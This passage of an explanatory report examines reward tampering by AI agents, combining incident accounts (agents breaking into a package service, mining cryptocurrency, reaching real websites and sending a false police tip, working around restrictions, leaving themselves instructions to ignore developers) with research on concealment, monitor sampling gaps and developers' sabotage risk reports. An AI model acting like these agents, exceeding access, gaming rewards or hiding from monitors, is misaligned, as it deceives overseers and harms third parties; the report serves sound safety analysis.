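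| Ability | Several days of coordinated intrusion | Enough to take control of a machine in the sandbox |
| Inclination | Clear, towards a test scorer | Clear for hacking, uncertain for tampering |
| A lasting change | No false score reported | Rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour affected later weights |

Agents can leave behind tools that other agents can use, as well as altered weights. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found keys and code from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. That model and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later, came from the same family but differed in their later stages of training.

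### Diverted computing power and real websites

The agent in *Let It Flow*, which had opened an outside connection during reinforcement learning, also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers learned of this from firewall alerts. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, then matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent had been running code. The case is evidence of failed isolation and unwanted behaviour. The agent was being trained on a reward at the time, but there is no sign that it tried to tamper with the reward or reach the grader.

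Anthropic's incidents mostly involved tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four cases in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anthropic called one pattern it saw "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

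In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. None of these actions altered a reward or a test score, but the cases from internal use are relevant to reward tampering because a model that works around restrictions on a website might also work around restrictions that protect a successor's training code.

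### Does training favour violations that nobody notices?

Agents in several of these cases wrote that an action broke the rules and then took it. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that current training can be expected to produce such behaviour. Baum considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

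A simple version of the calculation shows when breaking the rule pays. Let R be the reward for completing the task, p_v the chance of completing it by breaking the rule, and p_h the chance of completing it honestly. If the monitor catches a violation with probability d and the penalty is C, the violation has the higher expected reward when

$$(p_v - p_h)\,R > d\,C$$

On an impossible task, p_h is zero. Suppose R is 1, C is 2 and p_v is 0.5, meaning the agent has an even chance of getting away with a false solution. Breaking the rule is then the agent's better option whenever d is below 25%. If the agent could instead earn 0.3 by reporting honestly that the task is impossible, breaking the rule would be better only when d is below 10%.

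In this calculation, a violation counts as detected only if a penalty for it lowers the agent's reward. A firewall alert that sends engineers to look for an outside attacker does not lower the reward for that episode, and neither does a wiki moderator deleting a page. People or machines eventually noticed most of these incidents, but the agents' rewards may have been the same as if nobody had.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) consider agents that can also hide the evidence. In the simplest case, d is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the evidence survives until then. With the numbers above, if the evidence always survives, a 5% audit rate deters the violation when the penalty is more than 10. If only a tenth of the evidence survives, the penalty has to exceed 100, and if none survives, no penalty is large enough.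 They conclude that developers then have to reduce the gain from breaking the rule, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. They apply this to the Hugging Face attack, where agents expected a check and so put much of their effort into concealment.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) gives the broader version of Baum's argument. It compares two agents that handle confidential email. One never discloses a message, while the other discloses one if this would close a deal and nobody would notice. When a monitor would catch the disclosure, both keep the message confidential, so training cannot distinguish them. When the monitor would miss it, the second agent closes the deal and earns more reward. Training therefore favours the second agent, even if it has no hidden goal of its own.

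According to Baum and colleagues, a penalty also turns a rule into something to weigh against the gain from breaking it, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty even when detection is certain. They do not claim that every trained model behaves like the second agent. A model may learn a general aversion to disclosure that holds even when nobody is watching, but they argue that behavioural tests cannot confirm this, because the model may have recognised the test.

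That conclusion is somewhat too strong. OpenAI later reviewed its training runs with better detection methods than it had during the runs, so it could observe violations that had gone unnoticed. If a similar review found few violations, that would be some evidence of real restraint, though weaker evidence once models learned to expect such reviews.

The training runs fit Baum's argument best. In the library task, a violation went unnoticed and received a positive reward, and cheating became more common across the runs. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a run that penalised the same behaviour, so other causes could have contributed to the rise.

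The Hugging Face attack partly fits Baum's expectation that more training will make agents better at evading monitors. The agents hid their actions from the automated scorer they expected but showed little interest in hiding them from people. They had not learned to evade a monitor of their reasoning, where they described their cheating openly, apparently without considering that the same scorer might read it. In an earlier experiment that Baum and colleagues cite, an agent trained against such a monitor kept cheating, but its reasoning stopped revealing it.

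Baum's account of motivated reasoning also matches some transcripts. A reward reinforces the whole response, including any poor justification that led to the rewarded action. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but decided to continue after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Anthropic's "biased reasoning" looks similar, but neither case shows that training caused the reasoning.

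Other behaviour does not fit the argument well. Mining cryptocurrency would not help an agent complete its assigned tasks. Agents that ruined their own runs to inform others gave up any remaining chance of passing, and OpenAI suspects that their cooperation came from training with an official collaboration tool. Baum and colleagues mention an unreleased OpenAI model that sometimes left itself instructions to ignore the developer's messages in later work. OpenAI found no reward advantage in this and suspects a bug. Penalising violations more reliably would remove one source of such behaviour, but it would not remove bugs or habits that spread from other training.

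## Combining the findings into a judgement

Reward tampering requires all six conditions to hold at once, for the same model in the same setting. After checking each condition separately, an evaluator still has to judge what the results mean together, which is easiest when one condition clearly fails.

### The argument from a missing condition

If there is no live training signal, a model cannot tamper with its reward, however capable it is. In terms of probability, tampering can be no more likely than its least likely condition:

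$$P(\text{tampering}) \le \min(P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_6)$$

Tampering requires write access to the reward. If an evaluator estimates the chance of any such access at one in a thousand, the risk of tampering is therefore at most one in a thousand, and the evaluator doesn't need to assess the model's knowledge or goals to establish that limit.

Showing that a condition fails is the hard part, though some conditions are easier to rule out than others. The developer's staff can check whether a training signal is live by following the records. A lack of write access is weaker evidence, because a capable model may get past the barriers that enforce it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents in its July incident got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. A lack of ability may last only until the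 next model. A lack of inclination is harder still to establish, because a model may recognise when it is being tested. A lack of knowledge gives the least protection, since a model can find a way to tamper by accident.

An evaluator should therefore check first whether a reward signal exists, then whether the model has access to it, and rely on the model's limits or good behaviour only if both are true.

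### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

When no condition clearly fails, multiplying the estimated probabilities of the conditions understates the overall risk, because the conditions are not independent. Six conditions at 50% each, for example, would give a risk of only 1.6%. But a model that is good at breaking into systems can gain its own write access, read the grader's code once it is inside, and cover its tracks afterwards, so a single improvement in ability can help it meet four of the six conditions.

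Suppose an evaluator sees a 30% chance that a model is much more capable than its test results suggest. If it is, it has a 90% chance of understanding how its reward works, an 80% chance of being able to change it and a 70% chance of keeping the change hidden. If it is not, the chances are 20%, 5% and 5%. Averaged over both possibilities, the three conditions have probabilities of 41%, 27.5% and 24.5%, which multiply to 2.8%. The correct calculation multiplies within each possibility before averaging:

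$$0.3(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7) + 0.7(0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.05) \approx 15\%$$

The simple product is too low by a factor of more than five, even though every individual estimate was right.

The evidence for the different conditions is also linked. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the model's limited abilities mattered partly because they made the company confident that simple monitoring and alignment tests would catch bad behaviour. If Anthropic had underestimated those abilities, its evidence about the model's goals would also have been less reliable.

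The risk can also be lower if a model's access depends on its inclination to tamper. A developer that finds a model untrustworthy will probably give it less access, so the models most inclined to tamper may have the fewest opportunities. This helps only if the developer's tests detect the inclination.

A better method is to estimate the probability of each condition in order, assuming the earlier ones hold. For example, after establishing that an agent can write to reward code, the evaluator estimates how likely an agent with that access is to know what the code does. Even this may not produce a number worth publishing. Anthropic said its staff did not understand the routes to sabotage well enough to agree on a precise probability.

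### Two cases worked through

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to write the date-conversion function and lets it edit the test file. Meanwhile, the developer has another copy of the same model improving a grader that will help train the model's successor. The table applies the six conditions to both cases, using results from current models where they exist.

| Condition | Customer's coding assistant | Internal research agent |
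|---|---|---|
| Live training signal | None, if the developer does not train on the session (inferred from its policy) | Yes, the successor's (follows from the task) |
| A way to change it | No direct access to stored ratings or rewards (inferred) | Yes, through the grader; how much further its access extends is unknown to outsiders |
| Knowledge | Models can think about graders without writing about them (measured in training) | The task supplies it (inferred) |
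| Ability | Enough for a short edit (measured) | Enough for a short edit (measured); hiding it from reviewers is largely unmeasured |
| Inclination | The best models cheat in about 1% to 4% of ordinary test runs (measured); their rate of tampering is unknown | Two of twelve models acted secretly in one simulation (measured); the rate in real work is unknown |
| A lasting change | There is no reward to change (inferred) | Depends on review (unknown to outsiders) |

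The customer's assistant is easy to judge because no reward depends on its test results. It may delete the tests that its function fails and so give the customer a false result, but the first condition is still not met, and the model's cheating rate does not matter. The conclusion could change if the developer trained on customers' sessions, as Cursor does, because the assistant might then be able to alter the record of its session.

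For the internal agent, no condition clearly fails. The setting is realistic. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, states that staff used the model to train models and generate data, among other work, sometimes with no human operator. The argument that such an agent will not tamper therefore depends on whether it is inclined to and on the checks on its work.

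Anthropic described those checks in some detail. A person had to review code before it entered a shared codebase, and a Claude model reviewed it too but could not block it. A separate monitor, also based on Claude, examined at least 10% of most users' prompts to the company's coding agent after the event. If such a monitor samples 10% of prompts at random and recognises every suspicious one it sees, its chance of catching an attempt spread over n prompts is

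$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If 10% of prompts are randomly sampled for monitoring, the chance of sampling at least one prompt involved in tampering is 99% when there are 44 such prompts, 65% when there are ten, and only 10% when there is one. Sampling therefore works well against tampering spread over many prompts, but badly against a one-line change to a grader. Protection against that kind of change has to come mostly from the human reviewer, who may never see experimental code that nobody merges. METR recommended monitoring close to 100% of prompts.

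The evaluator can conclude that the internal agent is able to tamper with its successor's reward. How likely it is to do so remains unknown, because a single simulation is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in real work, and outsiders cannot tell how well review catches bad changes to graders.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's two sabotage reports are the most detailed public attempts to combine evidence of this kind. They define sabotage as a model misusing its access, without human direction, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The pilot report explicitly excluded lesser problems such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Reward tampering would therefore count as sabotage only if it could contribute to a catastrophe.

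Both reports begin with general claims about the model. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done in them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The reports then go through specific pathways to harm, nine in the pilot and eight for Opus 4.6. For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its actions would be, then rated each source of reassurance as weak, moderate or strong.

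The pathway closest to reward tampering is poisoning a successor's training data. A model that writes or edits this data could try to give its successor a hidden goal. It would need enough poisoned examples to have an effect, but each would have to be subtle and the total small enough to avoid an investigation. In both reports, Anthropic rated this as moderately difficult and requiring a moderate number of actions. Anthropic was most reassured by seeing essentially no sign of a motive. It also noted that a single lapse would not be enough, because one session could not produce enough data. Automatic filters and manual spot checks provided moderate reassurance, though the filters did not cover all the data.

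The point about single lapses does not apply to reward code, because one edit to a grader can change the reward in every later episode that uses it. A model might therefore need to misbehave only once. Such an edit is closer to another of Anthropic's pathways, in which a model inserts a few well-chosen bugs into safety research. Anthropic judged that its own monitoring and the model's inclinations each gave only moderate reassurance about that pathway. It also relied partly on the difficulty of finding a place where a small change would do great damage unnoticed, but an agent whose job is to edit a grader is already working in such a place.

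The argument also changed between the two reports as models improved. The pilot's claim that the model was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work no longer applied to Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Anthropic lowered its rating of monitoring from strong to moderate for a model that copies itself to an outside server, and from moderate to weak for one that manipulates government decisions. Its overall conclusion hardly changed, from "very low, but not completely negligible" to "very low but not negligible". Both conclusions may have been right, but without a number, readers cannot tell how much the risk grew in between.

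### METR's agreements and objections

METR reviewed both reports and agreed with both conclusions, though it disputed parts of the reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's main objection on the data-poisoning pathway was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current systems might already be able to poison the data if there were none.

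METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to hide its reward hacking. Anthropic had run a classifier on full transcripts and then on the model's reasoning and code comments alone, and the two rates of flagged hacking moved together. Anthropic expected that a model learning to hide its hacks would stop mentioning them sooner than it stopped committing them. METR replied that nobody knew what pattern concealment would produce. It considered learned concealment one of the most concrete ways the model could have become misaligned, because Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught and so might have rewarded the ones it missed.

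The review process turned up a mistake. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. An evaluator who relies on that reasoning to detect tampering needs to know this. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

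METR most doubted the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates only this one of the four general claims "uncertain". The model might have recognised the tests, and it had misbehaved in ways they did not catch. METR found cheating in 19 runs while measuring the model's time horizon, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR therefore thought Anthropic relied too heavily on its alignment tests to rule out data poisoning.

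METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but it is very little evidence about reward tampering inside Anthropic. The effects of a weakened grader would appear in a later model, and even then they might look like an ordinary training problem.

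### What the safety frameworks cover

The largest developers also publish frameworks that specify which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar misuse, automated AI research, and models that reason well enough about their situation to undermine human control. Anthropic's policy includes thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. None of these thresholds refers to reward tampering.

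The simplest tampering needs far less capability than these assessments describe. A model could be rated low-risk on all of them and still be able to rewrite an exposed reward file. The cybersecurity thresholds matter more when the reward code is well protected. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When an agent has that ability, keeping the grader on a separate machine is much weaker evidence that the agent can't reach it.

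Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promises in its policy to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published for regulators, mainly covers models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Those might include a model weakening its successor's grader, but would not obviously include the company's ordinary use of agents on training code.

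### What changed in late 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI changed how it runs and monitors models in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

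Cutting off an agent's internet access makes attacks like the one on Hugging Face much harder. It does less to protect the reward, because an agent can alter the inputs to its grader without leaving the sandbox. The message board that OpenAI's agents built was also on an internal service.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so the total delay depends mostly on how quickly somebody gives that order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule from August that should help. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the process stops. The alert of 27 June concerned real activity, so this rule should have halted the agents that on-call staff allowed to continue. But stopping a run does not reverse the training already done. If an agent has changed its reward, the developer also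 has to identify the affected updates and return to an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI wants to bring such measures together in safety cases, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation of AI, making it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

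A safety case for reward tampering could start from a claim such as "no agent in this run can change its reward for more than an hour before the run stops". This is easier to check than a claim that the risk is very low. The developer would support it with evidence on access, monitoring and recovery, and would say in advance which findings would refute it, such as a single successful write to the reward store by an agent in a test sandbox.

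Outside evaluators have also gained better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. It had kept a general right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. For reward tampering, the scope may matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator who cannot examine permissions and training records will have little to report.

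### How strong the published research is

The developers' arguments draw on published experiments, which are still few. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing and covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then settled each score by majority vote.

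Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking, in which they include tampering, "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They based the rating on two studies that both found the behaviour. They gave the first, Anthropic's 2024 experiment on reward tampering, a cautionary score on all three questions because the training was artificial and the tampering rare. The second, a 2025 test of reasoning models, measured the behaviour reasonably well but used questionable prompts with little variety. Neither study established how readily models would behave this way without special training or prompting.

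The rating for situational awareness was "weakly implausible", but the studies behind it cover models only up to mid-2025. Later models can often tell tests from real use and think about graders without writing about them. Using the review to argue that current models lack the knowledge to tamper would mean relying on evidence more than a year old. Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may always lag behind the newest models.

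They also decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. They suggest that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. This is less of a problem for reward tampering than for most, since a developer can give a model a real grader in an isolated training run and delete the resulting weights afterwards.

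### How these judgements go wrong

A developer may test the wrong model. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and its report allowed for small-scale use of new models before their assessment was finished, provided that staff oversaw any actions with real effects. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. A low cheating rate for the public version of a model is weak evidence about an internal version with different training and fewer safeguards. Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 partly addresses this problem with separate alignment assessments of variants, such as a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests.

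Tests of a single agent can also miss what a group would do. Anthropic argued that a harmful plan would have trouble spreading among copies of Opus 4.6, because they could communicate only in text that people or automatic monitors might read. It also argued that if such a plan reached hundreds of copies over several days, somebody would probably notice and stop it in time. Events at OpenAI later tested a similar assumption. Staff noticed the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue. An evaluator who relies on detection should therefore also ask what staff must do after detecting something.

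Even a sound judgement can quickly become outdated. When Anthropic finished the pilot in October 2025, it had already released two newer models that the report did not cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the February 2026 report's claims likewise do not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did list developments that would call its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 into question, including a model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 pace, and a setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. An equivalent list for reward tampering would include any new permission to write to reward code.

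Redactions can hide the evidence a conclusion depends on, but their number is a poor guide to how much they matter. Anthropic made five redactions in its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and METR, which had read the full text, said they had little influence on its conclusions. But the redactions in METR's assessment of research speed removed most of its best evidence. Readers can tell these cases apart only because METR was free to say how much the missing passages mattered. A developer that redacts a claim about who can change its rewards should at least let an outside reviewer say how much the redaction matters.
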